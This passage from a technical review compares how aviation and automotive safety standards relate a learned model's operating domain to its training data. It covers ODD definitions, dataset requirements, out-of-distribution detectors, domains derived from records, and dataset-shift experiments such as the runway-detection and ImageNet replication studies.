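The paper's use of "out-of-sample" causes a similar difficulty, with more serious consequences. Kaakai and colleagues divide the data that the model must process into in-sample data, which the developers used during learning, and out-of-sample data, which they did not. They say that one can reasonably expect acceptable generalisation, and a corresponding guarantee, on out-of-sample data. In statistics, such a guarantee covers new data from the same distribution as the in-sample data, but the paper's "out-of-sample" data includes everything else in the model's domain, even any part from which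 the developers have no examples.

Suppose a model's domain includes take-offs at 5,000 ft and 14,000 ft, but all its training data come from airports below 8,000 ft. A take-off at 14,000 ft is out-of-sample, and so is one at 5,000 ft that the developers did not use. A generalisation bound could apply to the model's average error on take-offs like the one at 5,000 ft, but not to its error on the one at 14,000 ft.

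## How automotive guidance relates operating conditions to data

The car industry defined the operational design domain (ODD), which limits where and when a driving feature may operate, years before it had any guidance on training data. It still treats the two subjects in separate documents. Detailed data requirements came in December 2024, in a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. A developer who uses a learned model has to combine these documents, because none of them covers every step from road conditions to images.

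### Limits on where a feature may drive

SAE International's J3016, the taxonomy that defines the ODD, gives the example of a driverless truck that collects parts at a seaport. In the 2021 edition, the truck may operate only by day, inside the port and on specific roads to a distribution centre 30 miles away, limits that a dispatcher could check with a map and a clock.

J3016's definition of an operational design domain (ODD) does not depend on how engineers built the system. J3016 counts airport shuttles on enclosed tracks as highly automated vehicles that have existed for decades, and the early ones had no training data. An ODD usually reflects what the technology can do, but it can also reflect business plans. A company might exclude a city because it expects too little revenue there, even if its model would drive well in that city.

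Each feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables define it, and operates as designed only when every variable meets its criteria. J3016 nevertheless allows for brief exceptions. In one example, a motorway feature requires clearly visible lane lines but reaches a short stretch where they are obscured. It keeps driving with the help of a map, other sensors or the car ahead, and asks the driver to take over only if the lines disappear for longer. The feature therefore has to handle some images that fail the ODD's condition, and developers who deleted every training image with obscured lines would lose examples they need.

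J3016 is voluntary and imposes no requirements, including on data. SAE International and ISO are drafting a successor to the ISO version.

J3016 also does not specify how to write down an ODD. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), supplies a taxonomy and a format. According to a public summary, its intended users include regulators and insurers assessing a deployment and companies planning where to offer a service. The taxonomy covers scenery such as road types, environmental conditions such as weather, and dynamic elements such as other traffic. It gives engineers a common way to list the conditions they permit, but the list does not have to include how often each one occurs.

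*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) lists operating conditions for an automated parking system. It divides fog into five classes by visibility, from more than 1,610 metres down to less than 60, and gives no frequencies. Its reason for defining an operational design domain (ODD), however, is that neural networks become unreliable in situations that deviate from the training distribution. An algorithm also refines the ODD's limits using simulated drives.

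One of the resulting rules covers a car travelling faster than 57 km/h in heavy rain. If the rule measures fog as the list does, it puts the car inside the ODD when visibility is below about 2.6 km and outside when the air is clearer. No engineer would choose that limit, and it presumably reflects which drives the simulator happened to produce.

### Hazards without a fault

A camera can miss a stop sign because the sun is low behind it, even though the camera, wiring and software all work as designed. ISO 21448 covers such cases. Rabe explains in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* that the standard deals with hazards caused by performance limits rather than faults, and has developers search repeatedly for the events that trigger them. The low sun is a triggering condition, meaning a condition in a scenario that sets off the hazardous behaviour.

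ISO 21448:2022 classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. If a known scenario is hazardous, the developers can improve the system or restrict its use. They cannot write tests for unknown scenarios, so they look for hazardous ones by driving on roads and in simulation.

Suppose test cars cover 30,000 miles without meeting a new hazardous scenario. If such scenarios occur independently and at a steady rate, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 miles, by the same arithmetic as for a rare condition missing from a dataset. The claim holds only for driving with the same mix of roads and weather as the test. A test on motorways in summer gives no upper bound on the rate on icy country lanes.

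Under ISO 21448, developers therefore have to cover the known triggering conditions, and their evidence about unknown ones depends on test driving that resembles operation, including in how often conditions occur. Coverage and frequency here refer to scenarios rather than training images, and Rabe notes that the standard has no explicit support for managing datasets.

### Requirements for the data

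ISO filled much of this gap in 2024 with *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). Readers must buy this document too, but Hawkins (2025) restates many of its requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a free worked example for BSI, the British standards body.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must analyse how flaws in a dataset could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and trace each dataset requirement to the safety requirement behind it. They must also define the AI system's input space. Hawkins divides this into a semantic part, which is an ODD structured according to ISO 34503, and a syntactic part, which covers the format of the inputs, such as image size and resolution. If the system meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the developers must report this to the engineers responsible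 for the vehicle.

Hawkins's example is a traffic-sign detector for British roads. The vehicle's engineers first decide how many missed stop signs they can accept per 1,000 miles. They then use the number of stop signs the car will probably pass in that distance to set the detector's maximum miss rate. If they accepted one miss per 1,000 miles, the detector could miss 2% of signs if they expected 50, but only 0.5% if they expected 200.

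The final requirement is for the detector to be right in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres. If every sign stays in view for the same number of frames, a detector could meet this requirement while completely missing one sign in 20, which is two or three signs on a route with 50.

Hawkins applies the four data criteria of AMLAS to about 52,000 images of German road signs in 43 classes. AMLAS is a method for assuring machine learning in any sector, which he and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021.

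| Criterion | Example requirement | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the car's camera, and show only signs used in the UK | Checked that the two cameras were comparable, and removed irrelevant German signs |
| Accuracy | Each labelled box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the labellers and checked random samples |
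| Balance | Every type of sign has the same number of samples | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | The data represent every viable combination of six features | Added synthetic effects to make up for a lack of heavy rain |

After developers remove the German signs, the data will still lack British signs that Germany does not use. Checking the balance requirement should reveal these gaps, because it applies to every sign in the British regulations, but developers could miss them if they only compare the classes they already have. Roadside signs will also tend to appear on the opposite side of the image, because Britain drives on the left and Germany on the right. This difference may not affect the detector much, but comparing cameras and resolutions would not reveal it.

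The completeness requirement is demanding. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three, so there are $4^3 \times 3^3 = 1{,}728$ combinations. For 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304 condition cells, more than the number of images. Even if half the combinations were impossible, the remaining cells would hold an average of about 1.4 images each.

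A dataset balanced across sign types does not match operational frequencies, because cars pass far more speed-limit signs than wildlife warnings. Hawkins recommends a different mix for the final test, with extra images at the extremes of each range and of difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. This mix does not match road frequencies either, so the test score does not directly estimate average performance on the road.

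The detector must reach its pass mark over the whole range of all six features. If it does, the mix of conditions matters much less. But in the robustness test, the chosen model reached the mark only up to a haze level of 0.5. One response Hawkins mentions is to limit operation to a certain level of fog, which would narrow the ODD to fit the model.

AMLAS, as Hawkins applies it, requires training data to cover the operating conditions and include enough examples of rare signs, but not to match how often each occurs in operation. ISO/PAS 8800 lets developers identify which properties of their datasets matter for safety, so the data must match operational frequencies only if their analysis shows this is necessary.

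### Safety cases and the UN rules of 2026

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. In it, the manufacturer has to argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe throughout its ODD, and that the training and testing of any learned model cover the ODD well enough. UL 4600 does not prescribe a number of miles or images, so the manufacturer justifies the amount and an independent assessor reviews the argument. The data mainly has to cover the ODD, but estimating risk in service also requires knowing how often each condition occurs in operation.

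A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation, No. 26. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it after release. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. WAM expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, while a summary from The Straits Times gives January 2027 as the start date.

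The regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to a meeting report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the technical regulation, lists virtual, track and road testing but no separate requirement for training data. Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in automated driving, describes the approach as technology neutral in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The lack of a separate training data requirement in the summary fits that description, because technology-neutral rules must also work for systems with no learned model.

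Two proposals from October 2026 would deal with AI more directly. GlobalAutoRegs lists a Dutch plan for an AI management system that would require manufacturers to have organisational processes covering the whole life of their data. Japan wants the UN group to discuss possible requirements for end-to-end systems, in which a single model does everything from perception to decisions.

### A detector with images from three cities

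Suppose a manufacturer trains a traffic-sign detector on 60,000 images from three cities, but the feature's ODD permits every public road in the country. The detector misses 1% of signs in towns and 6% elsewhere, and 40% of the signs that cars pass are outside towns. The national miss rate is then

$$0.60 \times 1\% + 0.40 \times 6\% = 3.0\%$$

A test with more images from the same cities would give 1%.

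Under J3016, the ODD is the whole country, regardless of where the images came from. An ODD in the ISO 34503 format would list rural roads among the permitted road types. Anyone who compared this list with the image records would notice the gap, provided the records included road type.

The manufacturer could still pass a data check modelled too closely on Hawkins's example, even with no rural images. The images come from the right camera and show only signs used in the country, so they meet both relevance requirements as written. If the cities contain every type of sign, the developers can also balance the classes. Completeness depends on rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage, but not on road type. Hawkins calls his list of features simplified, and AMLAS does not limit developers to it. In this case, they would have to add road type from the ODD.

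ISO 21448 offers another way to find the gap, because engineers would look for triggering conditions on rural roads, such as a hedge that might hide a sign until the car is close. The detector also has half as many frames in which to find the sign at 60 mph as at 30 mph, because the car covers the last 80 metres in about 3 seconds instead of 6. The engineers would need test driving outside the cities too, since city driving provides little evidence about the rate of unknown hazards on country roads.

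| Document | What the manufacturer would have to do | Coverage or frequencies? |
|---|---|---|
| J3016 | Nothing about the data; the definition lets it describe the whole country as one ODD | Neither |
| ISO 34503 | List the permitted roads, weather and traffic | A list of conditions to cover, with no match to frequencies |
| ISO 21448 | Search for rural triggering conditions and test outside the cities | Both, for scenarios |
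| ISO/PAS 8800 | Treat the missing rural images as a possible flaw in the dataset, then correct it or report the limit | Coverage; frequencies if the safety analysis needs them |
| AMLAS | Set requirements under the four criteria, with road type among the features | Coverage |
| UL 4600 | Argue that training and testing cover rural roads well enough | Coverage; frequencies to estimate risk |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk on any permitted road, and monitor it in service | Evidence about the whole system, with no separate data rule in the published summaries |

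The manufacturer could collect rural images or restrict the ODD to the three cities. Either would remove the mismatch in road types, but only the first could improve the detector's performance on country roads. If the manufacturer chose to collect images, it would have to decide how many, and none of these documents gives a number.

### Cars and aircraft compared

Car engineers tend to organise their evidence by scenario, while Kaakai and colleagues, writing about aviation, classify individual data points. One scenario can produce many data points. A car approaching a sign at 30 mph takes about 6 seconds to cover the last 80 metres, and a camera recording 30 frames a second takes about 180 images in that time. If the developers used every frame, the 60,000 images in the example could come from only about 330 approaches. An engineer who counted images in each condition cell, as EASA suggests,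 might consider a cell full when all its images came from one approach to one sign.

Rabe tries to combine the two by defining an ODD as a set of scenarios and linking each scenario to the data points that show it. A reviewer could then check whether every scenario has data and whether it has enough. The third check, whether the dataset represents the ODD without bias, again needs a reference distribution from another source. Rabe also proposes removing data that the ODD does not need. In the abstract, Rabe claims that this greatly reduces dataset size with no loss of performance, but lists the experiments that would measure this as future work.

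The number of domains also differs. Under EASA's guidance, developers can narrow the constituent's ODD without changing where the aircraft may fly. Under J3016, a driving feature has only one ODD, so if a detector fails in fog but engineers want the car to keep driving in it, they have to record the detector's limit elsewhere, such as in the input space in ISO/PAS 8800. In Hawkins's example, a pre-processing step can reject images that are too dark or noisy and have the car enter a safe state. The car also combines the camera's output with other sources of information, which might cover some of what the detector misses.

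In European aviation, EASA reviews the applicant's evidence, and its guidance includes specific objectives for the data. For cars, the ISO standards, UL 4600 and AMLAS are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them. Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 185 approve a type of vehicle before its sale and recognise one another's approvals. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving in July 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists July 2027 as the end of the comment period. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and testing methods, but none of the possible chapters is specifically about training data.

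An authority applying the UN regulation could ask about training images when it reviews the safety case, but the published summaries do not show that it has to. In a September 2026 paper, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK identified requirements in the regulation that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement.

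## What goes wrong when the training data stand in for the domain

Aviation and automotive guidance starts from written operating conditions. A developer could instead let operators use the system wherever its inputs resemble the training data. This rule has some appeal because nobody has to list conditions, so nobody can leave one out. *phepy* (2025), a benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors, states the assumption the rule depends on: a model "can no longer make valid predictions" on inputs outside its training domain. Similarity to the training data would be a good limit on use if that were true and the model also handled familiar inputs well.

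### A limit that pilots and drivers cannot check

A pilot can see whether it is daylight, but not whether the next camera image resembles the 14,433 images in a training set. The crew would have to rely on a detector to flag images that differ. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that nobody can say what share of such cases a learned detector misses, because nobody has a representative sample of everything that differs from the training data. Developers can still measure its false alarms and compare it with other detectors on chosen datasets.

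A written condition is easier to quantify. In the same paper's example, half of all use outside the intended scope happens because the vehicle has left Germany, and a check detects this 99% of the time. That check alone detects 0.5 × 99% = 49.5% of out-of-scope use. The one-half figure is also an estimate, but engineers can support it with data and expert opinion.

Detectors may not measure how closely an input resembles the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines a common kind of detector, which relies on a classifier's internal values or its confidence. Such a detector can identify unusual internal values or uncertainty about which label to choose, but neither establishes whether the input came from a different distribution.

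Li and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector could flag dogs as unfamiliar. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the detector scored an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is equivalent to chance.

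Some poor scores are due to faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as a complement to that of Li and colleagues, whose objection also applies to benchmarks without such overlap.

### Retraining moves the limit

A written domain changes only when somebody edits it, but a limit based on similarity to the training data changes whenever developers add data. If the detector uses the model's internal values, the limit can change even when the data stay the same.

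Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 versions of one network design, trained on the same photographs by different methods. They tested 21 detectors of unfamiliar images on each version, using eight sets of such images. Average detection improved as the network's accuracy rose to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. Some detectors got much worse with the more accurate networks while others hardly changed, and no detector was best for every training method.

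Retraining a runway detector to make it more accurate could therefore change which approaches the system accepts, without anyone deciding to. A check on simple image properties, such as the brightness check in the runway experiment, avoids this problem because it does not use the model, but its limits still change when the training images change.

### Accidents of collection become rules

Under the similarity rule, the manufacturer with traffic-sign images from three cities may let its system drive in those cities and in places that look like them, but not on country lanes. The rule excludes country lanes because the test cars never went there, not because anyone weighed the risks. If one of the cars happened to record a flooded street, the rule would permit driving through similar floods.

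The runway dataset has the same problem. The similarity rule would turn its many stray images from outside the landing cone into permitted approaches.

Engineers can have good reasons to exclude conditions from a model's domain when they lack data on them, as Kaakai and colleagues did for take-offs below sea level. In that case they left the constituent's domain unchanged, so anyone comparing it with the model's domain can see what the model does not cover. If engineers instead define the domain as whatever resembles the training data, the data cover it by definition, and a reviewer can never find them incomplete.

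Rare conditions are the most likely to disappear in this way. A rare type of fog can easily be missing from the data by chance. If the written domain includes this fog, its absence from the data is a fault the developers have to fix. Under the similarity rule, the fog is outside the permitted use, even if the airline bought the system partly for use on foggy mornings.

### A perfect detector of unfamiliar images

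Guérin and colleagues tested how well unfamiliarity predicts error, using classifiers for three collections of small images. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 show animals and everyday objects, and SVHN shows house numbers. They treated the ordinary test images as familiar and paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. Three sets contained classes the classifier had never learned, three had changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, and three had adversarial changes, which are designed to make a model fail. With two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, this gave 54 cases.

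They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that perfectly separated them from the familiar ones and count how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. Across the 18 cases with new classes, this detector missed a median of more than 7% of the errors. It missed a larger share in the cases with altered images, where it also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

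The 7% depends heavily on the mix of images. A classifier is always wrong about a class it has never learned, so when the new images come from such classes, the detector misses only errors on familiar images. Suppose a test has equal numbers of familiar and new images, and the classifier gets 7.5% of the familiar ones wrong. For every 100 images of each kind, the classifier makes 107.5 errors, and the detector misses 7.5 of them, or 7%.

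In service, perhaps only one input in 100 would be new. Among 10,000 inputs, the classifier would then make 100 errors on new inputs and about 743 on familiar ones. The same perfect detector would therefore miss 88% of the errors. The rarer new inputs are, the smaller the share of errors that detecting them can prevent.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The results depended on whether they scored the monitors on finding unfamiliar images or on finding errors, so a team that chose by the first score could pick the wrong monitor for safety. When they fitted one monitor only to training images that the classifier had labelled correctly, it caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, while the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but it suggests that some training images are not good examples of safe inputs.

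Some later work follows their approach. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the inputs are in-distribution. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) is milder, treating detecting out-of-distribution inputs and predicting errors as complementary parts of a classifier's reliability.

The runway experiment gives the best evidence for treating unfamiliarity as a warning sign. In six of the 15 combinations of damage type and strength that Dario and colleagues tried on the images, the distribution check let no wrong output through, but it did so by rejecting at least 99.8% of the images. They consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because the damage is rare in practice, but conclude that monitors like these make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

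### A detector that can only narrow the domain

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, keep the detector but make it subordinate to a domain written by people. Let $A$ be the set of images that the detector accepts as in-distribution, $D_X$ the set of images that belong to the written domain, and $C$ the set on which the network is certain of its output. They require

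$$A \subseteq D_X \quad \text{and} \quad A \subseteq C$$

If the domain excludes snow, the detector must reject snowy images, even if the training data were full of them. Resemblance to the training data is therefore never enough to accept an image, although a lack of it can be grounds for rejection. In the runway experiment, the distribution check accepted most of the images outside the landing cone, so it was far from meeting the first requirement.

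Cheng and colleagues also require the error rate to stay below an agreed limit whenever the network is certain. They count an output as correct if the network reports that it is uncertain. They point out that engineers can check the two set requirements separately, because neither depends on how the written domain relates to the network's certainty.

A low error rate on $C$ does not guarantee a low error rate on $A$. Suppose the network is certain about 10,000 images and wrong about 10 of them, an error rate of 0.1%. If the detector accepts only 1,000 of these images, including all 10 errors, the error rate among accepted images is 1%. Cheng and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by directly measuring the error rate inside the detector's boundary. The two requirements also need a third that sets a minimum for availability, since a detector that rejects every image meets both.

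Formal proof is difficult, so the paper proposes statistical tests. Testing the first requirement takes images from outside the domain, which a manufacturer could collect by selling the same sensors as part of a driver assistance feature. Owners would drive in many conditions, and the manufacturer could later upgrade the feature to automated driving with a restricted domain. To judge certainty without relying on the network's own confidence, engineers could make many small random changes to an image and check how the network's predictions change.

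Some domains have limits that do not show in an image. If a car may drive only in Munich, a standard detector is unlikely to tell Munich from other German cities. To meet the first requirement, it would have to reject nearly every street in Munich too. Cheng and colleagues recommend defining the domain by attributes such as weather or the features of pedestrians. That makes the detector's task more realistic, but the manufacturer may still need the geographic limit, which a satellite positioning receiver can check without using an image.

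### Deriving a domain from records

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, make a better case for letting data define the domain. Experts can often state the range of each parameter but not how the parameters depend on one another, especially when weather is involved. Records of past operation contain some of those dependencies. Their method uses records of conditions, such as altitude and speed, so it avoids the difficulty of comparing images.

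It has seven steps:

1. Label each record as inside or outside the domain, and set some of the inside records aside at random.
2. Merge the remaining inside records that fall in the same small cell, whose size comes from the resolution of the recording equipment. Each record that is left becomes an anchor.
3. Centre a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, on each anchor. Its value is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance.
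4. Set the width of each kernel from the distance to the nearest other anchor. Isolated anchors get narrower kernels.
5. Combine the kernels into one score between 0 and 1, called the affinity.
6. Calculate the affinity at every record labelled as outside. Wherever it exceeds a chosen limit, shrink the kernel that contributes most, and repeat until no outside record exceeds the limit.
7. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold. A condition is in the domain if its affinity reaches the threshold.

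With a single parameter, the kernel for anchor $x_i$ and the combined affinity are

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right), \qquad \alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two kernels each have the value 0.6 at some point and the rest are close to zero, the affinity there is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The largest possible width is $\tilde d\sqrt{\ln N}$, where $N$ is the number of anchors and $\tilde d$ is the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour.

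The threshold depends on what share of valid records the developers are willing to exclude by mistake. If they accept 10% and have set aside 999 records, the threshold is the 100th lowest affinity among those records. A future record from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling below it.

Merging the records in step 2 discards most information about frequency, because a condition recorded a thousand times creates no more anchors than one recorded once. The result is therefore a set of conditions, like a written domain, and is an estimate of the support of the distribution that produced the records.

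### How much of a known domain the method recovered

Christensen and colleagues first tried the method on artificial domains with known boundaries, using 1,000 anchors. They compared it with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every anchor. For a domain made of two separate discs, the derived region had an intersection over union of 0.86 with the true domain, against 0.49 for the hull. For a banana-shaped domain the scores were 0.78 and 0.34, and for a ring the two scores were almost equal.

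In a harder, five-dimensional domain, the region derived with a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside the true region. Choosing the threshold from held-out records worked much better. In tests on three domains, including the five-dimensional one, this method excluded at least 93.6% of outside points.

They then used data for two experimental aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one that advises on climbing or descending and the other on turning. Each system has a known domain, defined by simple ranges, that can be compared with the derived region. The results below use the threshold for a 10% budget and a million test points per system.

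| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used | 4 | 7 |
| Anchors | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Accepted points that were in the known domain | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Points in the known domain that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

The derived region rarely extended outside the known domain, but it left out much of that domain. For the vertical system, it excluded 41% of the permitted test points, although the budget was 10%. The two figures are consistent because the budget applies to future records from the same source, while the test points also covered parts of the domain that the recorded flights never visited.

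The method probably recovered even less of the domain than the 59% suggests. Christensen and colleagues spread half of the test points evenly over slightly widened ranges and made the other half by slightly shifting recorded points. The known domain contained 78.9% of all test points. At the lowest threshold they tried, the vertical region accepted 63.3% of those, or 49.9% of all test points, which is almost exactly the number of shifted points. If the region accepted nearly all the shifted points, it accepted hardly any of the evenly spread ones. Some of the evenly spread points may be combinations that no aircraft ever reaches, but the records provide no way to distinguish these from combinations that an aircraft will meet later.

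Christensen and colleagues also prove that the volume on which the derived and true regions disagree shrinks to zero as the number of anchors grows. The proof assumes that the anchors are independent and spread uniformly over the true region. Recorded flights meet neither condition, and a team would already have to know the true region to sample it uniformly. The aviation tests also relied on prior knowledge, because they used the known ranges to scale each parameter.

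### The objections applied to the derived region

The derived region is easier to check than resemblance between images because an onboard computer can calculate the affinity from measured parameters and warn the crew as the affinity falls. The crew could act on that warning, even though they could not inspect 622,110 kernels the way they can read "daylight only". The calculation does not help with parameters that nobody recorded, such as the air temperature in the take-off example.

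Retraining the model leaves the region unchanged, because the method does not use a learned model. The same records and settings always produce the same region. New records can change the region, but their effect shrinks as records accumulate. In an experiment on artificial domains, regions built from different random selections of 100 anchors had an average intersection over union of just under 0.8, compared with about 0.96 for selections of 3,000.

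The region still depends on which conditions happened to be recorded. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it includes unsafe conditions found in the records and leaves out valid conditions missing from them. In one test, they excluded encounters in which the other aircraft was within 300 feet vertically and at most 8 seconds from its closest approach. These encounters made up a tenth of the vertical system's records, or 62,192 of them. Once they were labelled as outside the domain, the region wrongly accepted only 0.55% of held-out points from the excluded zone. But people had to decide that these encounters were outside the domain, and without their labels the method would have used the records as anchors.

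The merging step gives rare conditions some protection, since a thousand clear days cannot outweigh one storm. But the range permitted around an isolated record is still very small. With one parameter and the vertical system's settings, an anchor five times the median distance from its nearest neighbour would have a kernel about 8% as wide as the maximum. At the system's threshold of 0.9923, only values within about 4% of the median distance on either side of the anchor would be permitted. Even a larger loss can fit within the budget. If 5% of an airline's landings are at night, a region that excludes all of them can still meet a budget of 10%.

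Christensen and colleagues describe the derived region as one piece of evidence in a broader safety case, not as a replacement for expert judgement. The region is most useful when compared with a domain that experts have written independently. A condition in the written domain but not in the derived region may need more data, or the experts may have drawn the domain too widely. A condition only in the derived region may be one the experts forgot, or one the aircraft should never have been in.

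## What goes wrong when the domain description stands in for the data distribution

A written domain is a sensible limit on use, but developers can mistake it for evidence about their data. They compare every image with the list of permitted conditions, find that all comply, and conclude that the data represent the conditions the system will meet in operation. The comparison is easy and anyone can repeat it, but it shows only that the dataset contains nothing from outside the domain.

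The training distribution $P$ and the operational distribution $Q$ can still differ for three reasons. The domain description may omit a parameter that affects the model. The proportions $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ of each condition $c$ may differ. The images may also differ even when the conditions match, for example when some are simulated.

Omitting a parameter such as season from the list also changes the images, because a dataset collected in summer will differ from what the system sees year-round under the same listed conditions. This problem is worth separating from a poor simulator because the remedies differ. Developers can add season to the list and photograph runways in winter, but those steps will not correct unrealistic asphalt in simulated images.

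### An experiment with real and simulated runways

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, trained runway detectors on real photographs, simulated pictures and mixtures of the two. The 1,000 real photographs were taken from an aircraft during daytime landings at 19 US airports. The flight simulator X-Plane 12 supplied 10,000 pictures of 199 airports, including those 19. One version of the simulated set showed only daytime scenes, and another was half night scenes.

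Every detector had the same design and was pretrained on COCO, a large public collection of ordinary photographs. The tests used 200 real daytime photographs and 200 real nighttime ones from the same eight airports, none of which appeared in training. The score is average precision, from 0 to 100, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Training images | Day score, simulated pictures all by day | Day score, half of them at night | Night score, half of them at night |
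|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated only | 59.0 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, drawn at random | 65.3 | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, in equal numbers at each step | 64.0 | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Both, in equal numbers, with an alignment penalty | 63.7 | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The alignment penalty pushes the network to represent real and simulated runways with similar internal values. The two day scores in the first row are identical because that detector was trained without the simulated pictures.

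### A condition missing from the list

The detector trained only on real photographs scored 58.6 by day and 15.2 at night. Suppose its domain description had covered the aircraft's position, the runway markings and the weather, but not the time of day. All 1,000 training photographs could satisfy that description, and so could every night landing, under the permissive rule that allows whatever a specification leaves out. Testing on more day photographs would not have revealed the problem.

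Reviewers are more likely to miss a property that people barely notice, like the air temperature missing from the take-off model, than an obvious one like time of day. The published runway domain does require daylight. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to identify every relevant property of an open road. They cite an analysis of synthetic data in which a pedestrian detector's performance depended heavily on attributes of the pedestrian. A domain description that contains only "pedestrians may be present" would not distinguish between those pedestrians.

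### The right conditions in the wrong proportions

A list can include every parameter that matters and still not indicate the average error, as the cargo operator's night landings showed. The mix of training images can also matter because it affects what the model learns.

Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding examples of a neglected case can make a model worse on other cases. Chigot and colleagues provide two small tests of this, with opposite results. When night scenes went from none to half of the 10,000 simulated pictures, the day score of the detector trained only on simulated pictures fell from 59.0 to 57.6. When the training data also included real photographs, the same change raised the day score from 65.3 to 66.8 under random drawing.

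The other test used the same images but changed the balance between real and simulated ones. Training took 10,000 steps of eight images each. Random sampling used every image about seven times, so only one image in 11 was real. Sampling equal numbers of real and simulated images used each real image about 40 times and each simulated image about four times. The equal mixture scored between 1.2 and 2.0 points lower than random sampling in all three comparisons.

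Differences this small could be due to chance, since each test set has only 200 photographs and the paper gives a single score for each detector. They are also much smaller than the 43-point gap between day and night for the detector trained without night images. On this evidence, getting the training proportions slightly wrong is much less serious than leaving a condition out. The proportions in the test data, however, directly affect the average score that developers report.

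### Two test sets made to the same recipe

Two older studies measured how much a hidden difference in proportions can change a test score. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used for about a decade to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each collection by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

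"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, built by closely following the original procedures. The 10,000 new ImageNet pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and were uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Paid online workers labelled them using the original instructions. The 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures came from the same larger collection as the originals, and two of the researchers labelled them. Existing classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set than on the old one, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

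To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error into three parts. Let $L_S$ be a model's error on the original test set and $L_D$ its expected error under the distribution behind that set, with primes for the new set:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The term $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is random sampling error, which for 10,000 images is at most about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence. $L_S - L_D$ is the advantage a model gets if its developers have tuned it to the original test images. If tuning had caused the drop in accuracy, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most years of tuning, but they lost slightly less than older models. On ImageNet, the accuracy of AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while that of the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

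The remaining term was $L_D - L_{D'}$, which comes from a difference between the two distributions. Recht and colleagues could restore the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by selecting only the easiest images from their candidate pool. They had carefully followed the original collection procedure, but it did not determine the proportion of easy and hard images.

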